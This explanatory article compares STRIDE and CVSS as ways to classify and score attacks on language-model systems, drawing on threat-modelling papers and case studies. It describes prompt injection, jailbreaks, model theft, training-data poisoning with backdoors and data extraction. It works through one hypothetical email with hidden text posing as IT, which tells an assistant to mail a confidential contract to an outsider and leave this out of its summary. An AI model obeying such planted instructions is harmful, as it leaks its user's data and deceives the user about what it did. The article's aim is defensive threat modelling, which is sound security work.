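# Do STRIDE and CVSS work for attacks on AI systems?

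## What STRIDE and CVSS do, and the attacks they are asked to classify

STRIDE and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) are software security tools that predate today's language models. Two Microsoft engineers drew up STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, in 1999 to help software designers work out how someone might attack a program. CVSS is a public method for rating the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and the severity scores in vendor advisories and news stories are usually CVSS scores. Security teams now use both tools on products built on language models, such as chatbots, email assistants and coding agents. These products face attacks that the tools' inventors did not have in mind. In prompt injection, for example, text that a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can also steal a model just by sending it questions.

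A team uses STRIDE while designing a system, before anyone has found a particular flaw, to list things that could go wrong. An analyst uses CVSS to rate a flaw after someone has found it. One tool may therefore work for an attack on an AI system when the other does not. A design team may easily classify model theft as information disclosure, while an analyst finds no flaw to score because the thief sent only queries that the service allows. Conversely, EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email draw private data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has a CVSS score regardless of which STRIDE category it belongs in.

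### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out STRIDE's six threat categories in *The Threats to Our Products*, an internal Microsoft memo of April 1999. Each category violates a property that a secure system should have. Microsoft later made STRIDE part of its Security Development Lifecycle, the security steps its product teams follow, and released a free tool that generates STRIDE threats from a diagram.

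| Category | Property it violates | Example on an ordinary website |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: people and machines are who they claim to be | An attacker logs in to a shop with somebody else's password |
| Tampering | Integrity: nobody changes data without permission | A buyer edits the price in the data his browser sends, and the shop charges the lower price |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can credibly deny what they did | A customer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no log to prove otherwise |
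| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the right people see the data | Changing the order number in a web address brings up another customer's invoice |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | A flood of junk requests keeps real customers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: people can do only what their role permits | An ordinary user opens the administrator's page by typing its address, because the server never checks |

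To apply the list, a team first draws the system as a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows the people and outside systems that interact with the software, the software's processes, the places that store data, and the flows of data between them. The team then adds trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. In a web shop, one boundary runs between the customer's browser and the shop's server, since anyone can make a browser send anything. Another may run between the server and the company that handles payments.

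The team then asks which of the six threats could occur at each element of the diagram. In STRIDE-per-element, a common form of the method, the type of element determines which threats the team considers. For a process, it considers all six. For data flows and data stores, it considers tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, plus repudiation if a store holds logs. For people and outside systems, it considers only spoofing and repudiation. The team gives the most attention to data flows that cross a trust boundary, because hostile data enters there. For each threat, the team chooses a countermeasure or accepts the risk.

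STRIDE has no severity scale, so it does not show which threat is worst. Its categories also overlap. For example, an attacker who logs in with the administrator's password has both spoofed an identity and gained privileges. This overlap does little harm when the aim is to notice threats, because recording one twice takes little time. It is more of a nuisance to anyone who wants to assign each attack to exactly one category.

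### CVSS and its base metrics

The first version of CVSS appeared in 2005. A council that advised the US president on infrastructure had commissioned it when vendors were rating flaws on their own scales. Later in 2005, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit, took over the system, which it still owns and maintains. Version 2 followed in 2007, version 3.0 in 2015 and version 3.1 in 2019. The current version, 4.0, came out on 1 November 2023, but many scores still use 3.1.

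To score a flaw, an analyst answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, the metrics. The base metrics describe the flaw itself, apart from any one user's circumstances or current attacks. There are eight in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, and half of them, the exploitability metrics, concern how an attacker makes the attack:

- Attack Vector records how far away the attacker can be: anywhere on the internet (Network), on the same local network (Adjacent), at the machine or working through a file that a user opens (Local), or with hands on the hardware (Physical).
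- Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. One of FIRST's examples of High is a race condition, in which the attack works only if it lands in a brief gap between two operations.
- Privileges Required records what access rights the attacker needs beforehand: None, Low or High.
- User Interaction records whether some other person has to do something first, such as install a program.

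Three more metrics, Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability, measure the damage. Each is rated None, Low or High, and if all three are None, the score is 0.0, however easy the attack is. The last metric, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw to something under a different security authority, the mechanism that controls who may use what. Scope changes if a flaw in a virtual machine gives an attacker control of the host computer, but not if a flaw in an application exposes that application's own database, even if the database has its own access controls.

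Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, three of the six STRIDE categories, each have a matching CVSS impact metric. Repudiation has none, but FIRST counts it as a loss of integrity when users can deny critical actions, for instance because the logs are poor. Spoofing and elevation of privilege have no impact metric either, so an analyst scores what the attacker can read, change or break after impersonating someone or gaining extra rights.

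The answers are recorded in a short string called the vector, which FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include with it. One of FIRST's examples for version 4.0 begins with CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H/UI:N and then lists the damage in the same shorthand. It describes an attack across the network (AV:N) that has no defence to evade (AC:L), needs administrator-level rights (PR:H) and needs no help from a user (UI:N). The attack does limited harm to confidentiality and integrity (VC:L, VI:L) and no other harm. The score is derived from the vector, and scores above zero fall into four bands: Low (up to 3.9), Medium (from 4.0), High (from 7.0) and Critical (from 9.0). Two people who disagree about a score can compare vectors to see where their answers differ.

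### What version 4.0 changed

The specification for version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has eleven base metrics in place of eight.

| Subject | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker is | Attack Vector | Attack Vector |
| What makes the attack hard | Attack Complexity | Attack Complexity (defences to evade) and Attack Requirements (conditions that must hold) |
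| Rights needed beforehand | Privileges Required | Privileges Required |
| Another person's part in it | User Interaction: None, Required | User Interaction: None, Passive, Active |
| Spread of the damage | Scope | No separate metric |
| Damage | One set of Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability | Two sets: one for the vulnerable system, one for subsequent systems |
| Injury to people | None | Safety, optional and outside the base score |

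CVSS 4.0 added Attack Requirements because the old Attack Complexity metric treated two kinds of difficulty alike. Some attackers have to defeat a defence such as address space randomisation, which shuffles a program's layout in memory so that an exploit misses its target. Others only have to repeat an easy attack until the timing is right. The first task is much harder, but version 3.1 lowered the score by the same amount for both, as FIRST explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). In version 4.0, Attack Complexity covers only the defences, and FIRST states that it does not relate to the time or the number of attempts an attack takes. Attack Requirements covers conditions that arise from how a system happens to run and were not put there for security. These include race conditions, and FIRST notes that the attacker may have to launch such an attack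 several times before it works. The wording matters for language models because they can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

User Interaction now distinguishes Passive interaction, where the victim uses the system as usual (such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered), from Active interaction, where the victim does something deliberate (such as importing a file in a specific way or dismissing a security warning). FIRST also added a remark to Privileges Required that an account generally does not count as a privilege if anyone can open one and the attacker can do so as part of the attack. Many AI services offer such accounts.

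CVSS 4.0 removed the Scope metric, which changed how analysts record damage that spreads beyond the flawed system. Under 3.1, when the scope changed, they scored only the component with the more severe impact. They now score the impact on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems separately. The vulnerable system is the one with the flaw, plus anything that exists solely to serve it. In FIRST's example, a smart speaker and the database behind it count as one system. Anything else affected is a subsequent system. For an assistant that reads a user's mail and can act in other programs, the analyst has to decide which components count as part of the assistant, and the vector will depend on that decision.

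Safety appears in two places in CVSS. A vendor can use the optional supplemental Safety metric to indicate whether an attack could predictably injure someone. Present means major injuries to at least one person, or worse, and Negligible means minor injuries at most. This metric never alters the score. A customer who runs the system where lives depend on it can also enter Safety among the environmental metrics, which adapt a score to a particular installation, and there it affects the score. In both places Safety refers to bodily injury, not to what AI developers mean when they call a model's output "unsafe".

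CVSS 3.1 calculates scores using a formula with fixed weights, while 4.0 bases them on expert judgments. According to FIRST's guide, its working group sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was more severe, and ranked the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players by their results. Five members of the group then marked where they thought one severity band should end and the next begin, and the group averaged their answers. A CVSS 4.0 score is in that sense a repeatable form of expert opinion, and it was not derived from measurements of the damage that attacks have done.

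FIRST also published a standard way to add metrics to CVSS version 4.0 for sectors such as privacy and car-making. The official metrics must stay in place, but anyone who wants metrics for AI systems can add them without giving up CVSS. Microsoft has a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems.

### Severity and risk

A base score measures severity, not risk, and FIRST warns in the guide against using it alone to assess risk. Analysts calculate it for the reasonable worst case. They assume that the attacker knows the target well and that the target has any particular configuration the attack needs. They don't consider whether anyone is carrying out the attack, how many customers it would affect or how much it would cost.

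Users of the software can supply part of what the base score leaves out. The threat metric in version 4.0, Exploit Maturity, lowers the score when nobody has reported an attack or published a method for one. The environmental metrics reflect how much the system matters to its owner and what protections surround it. A flaw has the same base score on a bank's public payment server as on a test machine with no network connection, and only the test machine's owner can lower the score for that machine. FIRST asks people to label a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental metrics, and it regards CVSS-BTE as much closer to risk. Vendors and public databases normally give only CVSS-B scores. Some complaints about CVSS scores for AI flaws are about people reading a base score as a risk rating, and those complaints would apply to any software.

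### CVE records, the National Vulnerability Database and CWE

CVSS scores usually appear with a CVE record, which gives one known vulnerability a unique number. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE programme with US government funding. Software vendors, open-source projects, security companies and national response teams also issue numbers, with vendors covering their own products. The issuer describes the flaw and often adds a CVSS vector. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, republishes the records and may add its own score. It supports CVSS 4.0 and older versions. MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of flaw that cause vulnerabilities. SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command, is one CWE entry, and thousands of CVE records are cases of it. MITRE announced CWE 5.0,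 with 16 new weaknesses, in its *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October.

Competent scorers can disagree over CVSS values for any software flaw, not just for attacks on AI. The NVD publishes comparisons of such scores. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) includes CVE-2025-23385, a flaw in a product from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. JetBrains rated Attack Complexity High and Scope Changed. NIST's analyst rated Attack Complexity Low, having found no race condition and no secret the attacker had to obtain, and Scope Unchanged, having found no sign of an attack across a security boundary.

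The system is also under strain. By mid-September 2026 there were just over 67,000 CVE records for the year, and a forecast put the full-year total at 96,000 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). Two months later the total had already passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth to researchers who use AI to hunt for flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has proposed a plan for better records, but the experts in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) are sceptical about it. NIST has asked the public how to modernise the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

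### The attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for instance to make a shop's chatbot ignore its instructions and grant a refund. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The victim may have done nothing more than ask for a summary of the day's mail.

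A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Many people use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and a single prompt can be both. In a plain jailbreak, though, the user is attacking the developer's rules and may leave everyone else's data and computers untouched.

Model theft, or model extraction, means obtaining a model's weights, its architecture or a working copy of its behaviour without permission. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who breaks into a server can copy them like any other file. A thief without server access can send the model many queries and train a second model on its answers.

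An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker does not change the model, and the change to the input is often too small for a person to notice or care about. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may lead a car's camera system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips material into the data that the developer trains on, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase or image. The attack may end long before anyone uses the model.

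In training-data extraction, an attacker queries a trained model until it reproduces passages it memorised in training, which may include names, telephone numbers or passwords. This differs from model theft, in which the attacker obtains the model itself or an imitation of it. Both attacks can succeed with only an ordinary user's access.

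## The case that STRIDE already covers AI systems

STRIDE sorts threats by what an attacker achieves, such as reading private data or impersonating someone, not by how they do it. People who think it already covers AI systems regard prompt injection and similar attacks as new ways to achieve outcomes that STRIDE already lists. If a company's AI assistant emails a confidential contract to a stranger, that is information disclosure, whether the stranger used a stolen password or an instruction hidden in an email. The security firm Bishop Fox argues in *Taking Maestro in Stride* that AI doesn't break STRIDE, but warns that components no longer have fixed roles, because an agent built on a language model can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time.

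The argument works only if the team analyses the whole application. A diagram of the model alone shows one box with text going in and out, so there is nothing to apply most of the six categories to. The team also has to treat the model as untrusted and assume that an attacker may have chosen any text it produces. Web developers already treat browsers this way, and make the server check whatever the browser sends.

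### An email assistant as a data-flow diagram

A company might give its staff an assistant that reads an employee's email, searches company files and calls tools, which are functions that let a model act on other programs. These tools can also send messages and add calendar entries.

Employees and everyone else who can email them are outside the system. The system has three processes. The controller, which is ordinary code, assembles the text for each request. The model reads that text and returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The tools fetch, search and send. Its four data stores are the mailbox, the company files, the assistant's saved conversations and a log.

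When an employee types a request, the controller adds the company's standing instructions and any emails or files the tools have fetched, then passes everything to the model as one prompt. The controller then either shows the model's reply to the employee or runs the tool specified in the reply. Commercial products work similarly. Microsoft tells customers who build agents on its Copilot assistant that Copilot combines the user's prompt, the agent's custom instructions and data from outside actions, and that all of this might influence its behaviour.

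The diagram needs several trust boundaries. The three around the model follow *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a worked STRIDE analysis of a similar system by the security consultant GTKlondike.

- One boundary runs between outside senders and the mailbox, since anyone can put text there.
- Another runs between the model and the people and content that supply its text. GTKlondike treats it as a two-way boundary: hostile text can go in, and the model's output can carry an attack back to the user, for instance as code that runs in the user's browser.
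- A boundary between the model and the tools stops the controller from running whatever the model asks for.
- A boundary between the model and the private data stores matters because a model can't enforce access rules itself.
- If another company hosts the model, there is also a boundary between the two companies. Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, points out in *Strategy for threat modeling AI* on the Shostack + Friends Blog that anyone who calls someone else's model has to worry about the information each call discloses.

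GTKlondike would protect the private data by treating the model's requests like an ordinary user's and checking them at the data store. In the email assistant, the file search would run with the rights of the employee who asked. The model then can't open any file that the employee couldn't, however badly it behaves. The team can decide to do this without knowing how prompt injection works.

Where the team draws the trust boundaries matters a good deal. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) describes a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries. Its analysts treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. The same assumption would be dangerous in the email assistant if the team put the controller and the model inside one boundary, because the text of a stranger's email passes between them. Microsoft's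 *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends documenting the tools' permissions along with the data flows and trust boundaries, which would at least show the team how much harm such a mistake could do.

### A threat in every category

The security blog Embrace The Red suggests looking for at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset, in *Threat modeling a machine learning system*. Finding one in each category is easy enough for the email assistant as a whole.

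| Category | Threat to the email assistant | A countermeasure outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's email poses as a notice from the IT department, and the model follows it as if IT had written it | Accept approvals only from the employee's own logged-in session |
| Tampering | Someone edits a shared file so that the assistant gives staff a false bank account number for a supplier | Limit who can edit the files that the assistant searches, and keep earlier versions |
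| Repudiation | The assistant accepts a supplier's offer by email, and the employee denies having asked for that | Log the request, all the text the model read and every tool call |
| Information disclosure | The assistant quotes a salary file to an employee who has no right to open it | Search with the employee's own access rights |
| Denial of service | An email leads the assistant to open thousands of files, which uses up the month's budget for the model | Cap the spending on each request and each user |
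| Elevation of privilege | A stranger with no account gets the assistant to send messages from the employee's address | Withhold the sending tool while the assistant is reading outside mail |

Repudiation takes the most thought, and Embrace The Red remarks that people often forget it. On an ordinary website, a log entry under a customer's account is fair evidence that the customer, or at least someone with the customer's password, placed the order. The assistant's log may show only that the assistant accepted the supplier's offer on the employee's behalf, not whether the employee asked for that, the supplier planted the instruction in an email, or the model misread an innocent message.

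To tell these cases apart, the company has to keep the full text the model read and the origin of each passage. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends logging prompts and context, attributing actions clearly and signalling when untrusted data influences an output. Even a complete log may leave some doubt, because it records what the model read, and that alone can't establish which passage led to the action.

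Cryptographic signatures don't settle the dispute either. Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, adapt STRIDE to multi-agent systems and propose that each agent sign its messages, which they assume removes all risk of repudiation. A signature would prove that the email assistant sent the acceptance, but the employee and the supplier already agree on that and disagree about who wanted it sent.

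Denial of service fits well when the attacker wants to stop the assistant working, but less well when the attacker wants to run up the company's bill. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one, and an outsider who controls an incoming email can influence how many tokens the assistant uses. If the company has a spending cap, the assistant stops for everybody once the attacker has used up the money, which is an ordinary loss of availability. Analysts generally file the attack under denial of service even when there is no cap, although the assistant may then keep working for every employee and the company's loss is financial.

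### One email in four categories

Suppose an attacker emails the employee an invoice. Below it, in white letters on a white background, is a passage that claims to come from the IT department. It tells the assistant to find the company's contract with a rival supplier, mail it to a certain address and leave all this out of its summary. The employee, who can't see the passage, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. If the attack works, it goes through four of the six categories:

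1. The controller puts the email into the prompt, and the model takes a stranger's words for an order from IT. This is spoofing.
2. The hidden passage changes the task from summarising to searching and sending. It also changes the summary, which no longer gives the employee a true account of the mailbox. Both changes are tampering.
3. The assistant searches the company files with the employee's rights, which the attacker doesn't have. This is elevation of privilege.
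4. The assistant mails the contract to the attacker, which is information disclosure.

Published STRIDE classifications of prompt injection don't agree. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists it under both spoofing and tampering. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) consider an email whose hidden instruction makes an agent run malicious commands. They classify this attack as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but not as spoofing. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents on a user's own machine, classifies untrusted text that a model takes for a trusted instruction as tampering. The audit has a separate category for tampering at the point where the software dispatches tools and loads new skills.

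This is normal for STRIDE. Its categories overlap, so older attacks also fall under several of them, and security teams have worked with that overlap for years. In a SQL injection, for example, the attacker alters a database command (tampering) and may then read the customer table (information disclosure), log in as the administrator (spoofing and elevation of privilege) or delete all the data (denial of service).

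The overlap even helps a design team, because each step is a separate chance to stop the attack. If the model follows the hidden passage, a rule against mailing company files to unfamiliar addresses would still keep the contract inside the company. A team that classified prompt injection only as tampering might only try to filter the incoming text.

A better objection to the mapping is that the right label can lead to the wrong countermeasure. The usual defence against tampering is to check that nobody has altered the data, for instance with a digital signature. But here the email arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, so a signature on it would be valid. The attacker may also have sent it from a genuine account under a real name, in which case authenticating the sender, the usual defence against spoofing, would not detect the attack either. Microsoft, where STRIDE began, now thinks that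 AI creates attack surfaces which "do not map cleanly to classic threat models", partly because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream.

A defender of STRIDE can reply that the team has applied the label to the wrong element. The attacker has tampered with the prompt, not the email, and the identity in question is that of whoever gives the model its instructions. To see this, the team has to draw prompt assembly as a separate step with a trust boundary. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* puts a boundary there, and Microsoft also advises treating prompt assembly as a security boundary. Ordinary STRIDE diagrams can show this step, and STRIDE doesn't need a seventh category to cover it. The team still lacks a dependable way to protect the prompt, though, so it has to rely mostly on limits around the tools and data.

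### STRIDE tables for four deployments

Moia and colleagues applied the six categories to a much wider range of attacks. Their search returned 2,217 works on the security of language models. After removing duplicates and works that were off topic, too thin or only surveys of other research, they had 156 that propose attacks or defences. Following citations added 42 more, for a total of 198. The researchers listed 52 threats and then used STRIDE to analyse four typical deployments.

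| Deployment | Entries | Entries with more than one STRIDE letter | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a chatbot model from scratch | 6 | 3 | Posing as a software vendor: S, T, D, E |
| Chatbot running on the user's device | 9 | 2 | Reading data from the device's physical side effects, such as power use: I |
| Application in the cloud that calls a model | 14 | 10 | Abuse by an insider: T, I, D |
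| Agent that assists a user | 11 | 8 | Email with a hidden instruction: T, I, D, E |

All 40 entries have at least one STRIDE letter, and 23 have several. Spoofing and elevation of privilege never appear alone, which makes sense because attackers usually want a false identity or extra rights in order to do something else. Repudiation appears in all four deployments, mostly as a lack of logging. For the chatbot on a device, it also includes an unusual case where an attacker impersonates a user, who then can't prove that someone else sent the malicious requests.

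This is good evidence that the categories are broad enough for security attacks on language models, but weaker evidence that they fit without adjustment, because Moia and colleagues first adapted the definitions. For example, they defined tampering to include manipulating a model's inputs and outputs, and information disclosure to include extracting memorised training data from a model. They also left out hate speech and other unethical output, which would have been harder to fit into the categories.

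The tables also contain CVSS 3.1 scores, which Moia and colleagues adjusted for each deployment. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 for the cloud application but 5.0 for the chatbot on a device, where the attacker needs access to the device itself. The email with the hidden instruction scores 7.1. An insider attack is more likely when a cloud provider hosts the model, since the provider's staff have access as well as the company's own. Moia and colleagues consider this difference important, but CVSS has no way to reflect it.

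Their explanation of the score for "token wasting" is less satisfactory. In this attack, someone steals a user's API key, the secret code that identifies a program to the model provider, and spends the user's money or allowance. Moia and colleagues say the score rises when the privileges the attacker needs fall from High to None, because the attack becomes more likely to succeed. CVSS does work in that direction. With the rest of their general vector for token wasting unchanged, going from High to None raises the score from 6.2 to 6.9. But their general vector already has None, with a score of 6.9, and the score for the chatbot on a device is lower, at 4.8. Their classification is more consistent than their scoring here, since they treat token wasting as an attack on availability in both cases.

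### Classifying a known threat and discovering a new one

Moia and colleagues had their list of 52 threats before they assigned any STRIDE letters, so they were classifying attacks that somebody had already described. A design team often has only a diagram, and has to use it to think of attacks it didn't already have in mind.

Someone who knows about prompt injection can fit it into a STRIDE analysis of the email assistant within minutes. A team that has never heard of it may use STRIDE correctly and still miss it. When the team considers tampering on the arrow from the mailbox to the controller, it may think only of somebody altering messages in transit, and add encryption.

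Shostack made this point about an earlier generation of AI systems. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which supplemented Microsoft's existing threat modelling practice. A companion document listed 11 kinds of attack on machine learning, including perturbation, in which an attacker alters an input to produce an adversarial example. In the scenario for perturbation, an attacker with no special privileges adds noise to an X-ray image so that a system classifies a normal scan as abnormal.

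In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack sketched the X-ray system and disagreed about the privileges an attacker needs. He explained that an attacker who has altered an image still needs permission to write it back to the hospital's image store. Altering the image is also tampering, which is a STRIDE category. But he did not expect analysts who use STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks "without special training". He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to create a new model.

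Tampering suits the X-ray case because the image belongs to the hospital, but it fits less well when attackers submit their own inputs. In its severity table for AI flaws, Microsoft describes perturbation as stealthily modifying a query to get a desired response from a model. If the query is the attacker's own, nobody else's data has changed. Embrace The Red likewise found that most attacks on machine learning map easily to STRIDE, but that perturbation was harder to map.

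The closest thing to a test of discovery is a study of a system much like the email assistant, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The system is a small company's software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The researchers applied three published threat modelling methods to the parts that use language models, then compared the results with a list of the ten main risks for such applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

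One method uses STRIDE-based lists of threats, including several older attacks on machine learning. It identified data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and denial of service, but not prompt injection. The other two methods include catalogues of attacks on AI, and both identified prompt injection in all four processes the researchers examined. Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

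The comparison covered only one system, and the result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to OWASP's list. The STRIDE-based method did include "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates inputs to change a model's behaviour or get around its intended processing. The researchers matched conservatively and didn't count this as prompt injection, though a more generous reader might have. The AI catalogues also had gaps, since none of the three methods identified risks from the software supply chain or from giving a model too much freedom to act, both of which OWASP lists.

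A defender of STRIDE can accept all this and still keep the six categories. Analysts learned about SQL injection from training, colleagues and catalogues of past attacks, not from the word "tampering". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which STRIDE analysts often overlooked threats, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. On this view, a team that misses prompt injection needs more knowledge but can keep its method. The analysts of the healthcare assistant, for example, applied STRIDE to each element of the diagram but took their attacks from OWASP's list, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI and older lists of cyber threats. Others prefer to change STRIDE itself. Mauri and Damiani (2021) adapt it in *STRIDE-AI*, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category.

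Treating the model as untrusted also helps a team find some threats even if nobody can explain how an attacker would cause them. A team that assumes the model may produce any tool call will eventually consider one that mails a contract to a stranger. It will then find the elevation of privilege at the tools and the information disclosure at the outgoing mail. The assumption helps less when the harm lies in an answer that looks normal, such as a summary that leaves out an important email, because no tool call crosses a boundary and the employee has no obvious reason to check.

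In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) still applies STRIDE to the entire system and considers ordinary data-flow diagrams adequate for language models and their tools. For the parts that contain a language model, he adds eight threats, beginning with prompt injection and including over-reliance on the model. He intends them as "prompts, rather than categories", and warns that a team may find a real threat but struggle to decide which heading it belongs under. For the email assistant, the team would ask how someone could inject a prompt, and could then use STRIDE to trace what the injected text might do to the mailbox, the files and the tools.

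## The case that STRIDE needs new properties or categories

Critics of STRIDE think its six categories, or the security properties behind them, cover too little of what can go wrong in an AI system. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI redefines the properties for machine learning. The ASTRIDE tool adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents. MAESTRO, a framework for agents, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each.

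Defenders of STRIDE answer all of these proposals by saying that the new items are causes, while STRIDE sorts effects. That is true of most of the items, but a few describe harms that no STRIDE category covers well.

### STRIDE-AI: new definitions for the six properties

In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani keep all six categories. They argue that the property behind each needs a definition suited to machine learning, because assets such as training data fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't.

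| Property | Category that violates it | Definition for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | It is possible to verify that an output came from the model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised outsiders can't change or add to the information that a model uses or produces at any stage of its life |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
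| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs |

Availability changes the most. A server that answers every query promptly with nonsense is available in the ordinary sense, but not under this definition.

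Mauri and Damiani also define confidentiality more precisely for training data. Suppose a developer trains a model F on a data set f, then replaces one entry, e, with a random entry, r, and trains a second model, F′, on the changed data set. The data set is confidential if observing F reveals the same information about e as observing F′, which was trained without e. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this test completely. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar training example, so it has to store its training examples, and whoever hosts the model receives them all.

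The analysis starts from assets and works towards threats:

1. The analyst lists the assets at each stage of the model's life, such as raw data, labelled data, validation data and the model's outputs.
2. For each asset, the analyst works out how it could fail. Labelled data fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, is more fragile, since a single altered item may raise the measured error and end the training too early.
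3. The analyst matches the failures to properties, and the properties to STRIDE categories. Labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats to look for are spoofing and tampering.
4. With the system's developers, the analyst works out what an attacker would need for each threat and draws the conditions as a tree.

Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures for Light-source, a solar energy company. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company then labels the readings and streams them to an outside platform, which trains the model. The tree for tampering with this stream had two branches, injecting false readings and flipping the labels on real ones. The loggers' signatures ruled out injected readings but not flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the logger has signed.

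The analysts then rated the threats with DREAD, an older Microsoft method that averages five scores from 1 to 10. Tampering scored 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both medium risks. Mauri and Damiani themselves warn that DREAD ratings can be inconsistent, so the 0.4-point difference means little.

STRIDE-AI largely accepts the point about causes and effects, since it keeps STRIDE's list of effects and gives the analyst a more detailed list of things to protect. That list separates labelled, validation and test data, which a data-flow diagram might show as a single store. But an analyst using plain STRIDE could have found the same weakness by considering tampering at the step where the company adds labels, and the case study included no plain STRIDE analysis for comparison.

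The new definitions can also put an attack in a different category without adding any information about it. In an append attack, an attacker adds random samples to the training set until no model trained on it gives meaningful answers. Mauri and Damiani describe this as an attack on availability, but their mapping for labelled data lists only spoofing and tampering.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a second scheme with the same name, gives each STRIDE category an AI counterpart. For example, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training, which includes jailbreaking. Under Mauri and Damiani's definition of authorisation, however, a subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot commits no violation, because the subscriber is an authorised party who sends an input and receives an output.

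Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their scheme on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They sent it 50 hostile prompts, three times each. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of emails. The drop is evidence about those two defences, which a team could have chosen after an ordinary STRIDE analysis.

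### ASTRIDE: a category for attacks on agents

The A in *ASTRIDE* stands for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". The category includes prompt injection and context poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in an agent's memory or in the text it is using. It also includes unsafe tool invocation, where the agent uses a tool in a harmful way, and reasoning subversion, where an attacker steers how the agent reaches a decision.

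The reply about causes and effects is strongest here. Context poisoning is tampering with a data store. Unsafe tool invocation is elevation of privilege if the attacker had no right to use the tool. Prompt injection can lead to any of the six effects, as in the email assistant example. The items in the new category also aren't mutually exclusive, because an attacker may use prompt injection to cause unsafe tool invocation.

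Still, a seventh letter may work as a reminder. An analyst who goes through the letters for every element of a diagram will reach A and have to think about prompt injection. Shostack's list of extra prompts for language models also serves as a reminder, but it is more specific and leaves the six categories unchanged. An A beside a component shows only that something about the agent needs attention. The team still has to work out whether the danger is a leak, a false record or an outage before it can choose a countermeasure.

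Most of the work on ASTRIDE went into automation. The user submits an image of the system diagram. Three vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, each list the threats they find, the affected components and suitable countermeasures. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the lists and writes the final threat model.

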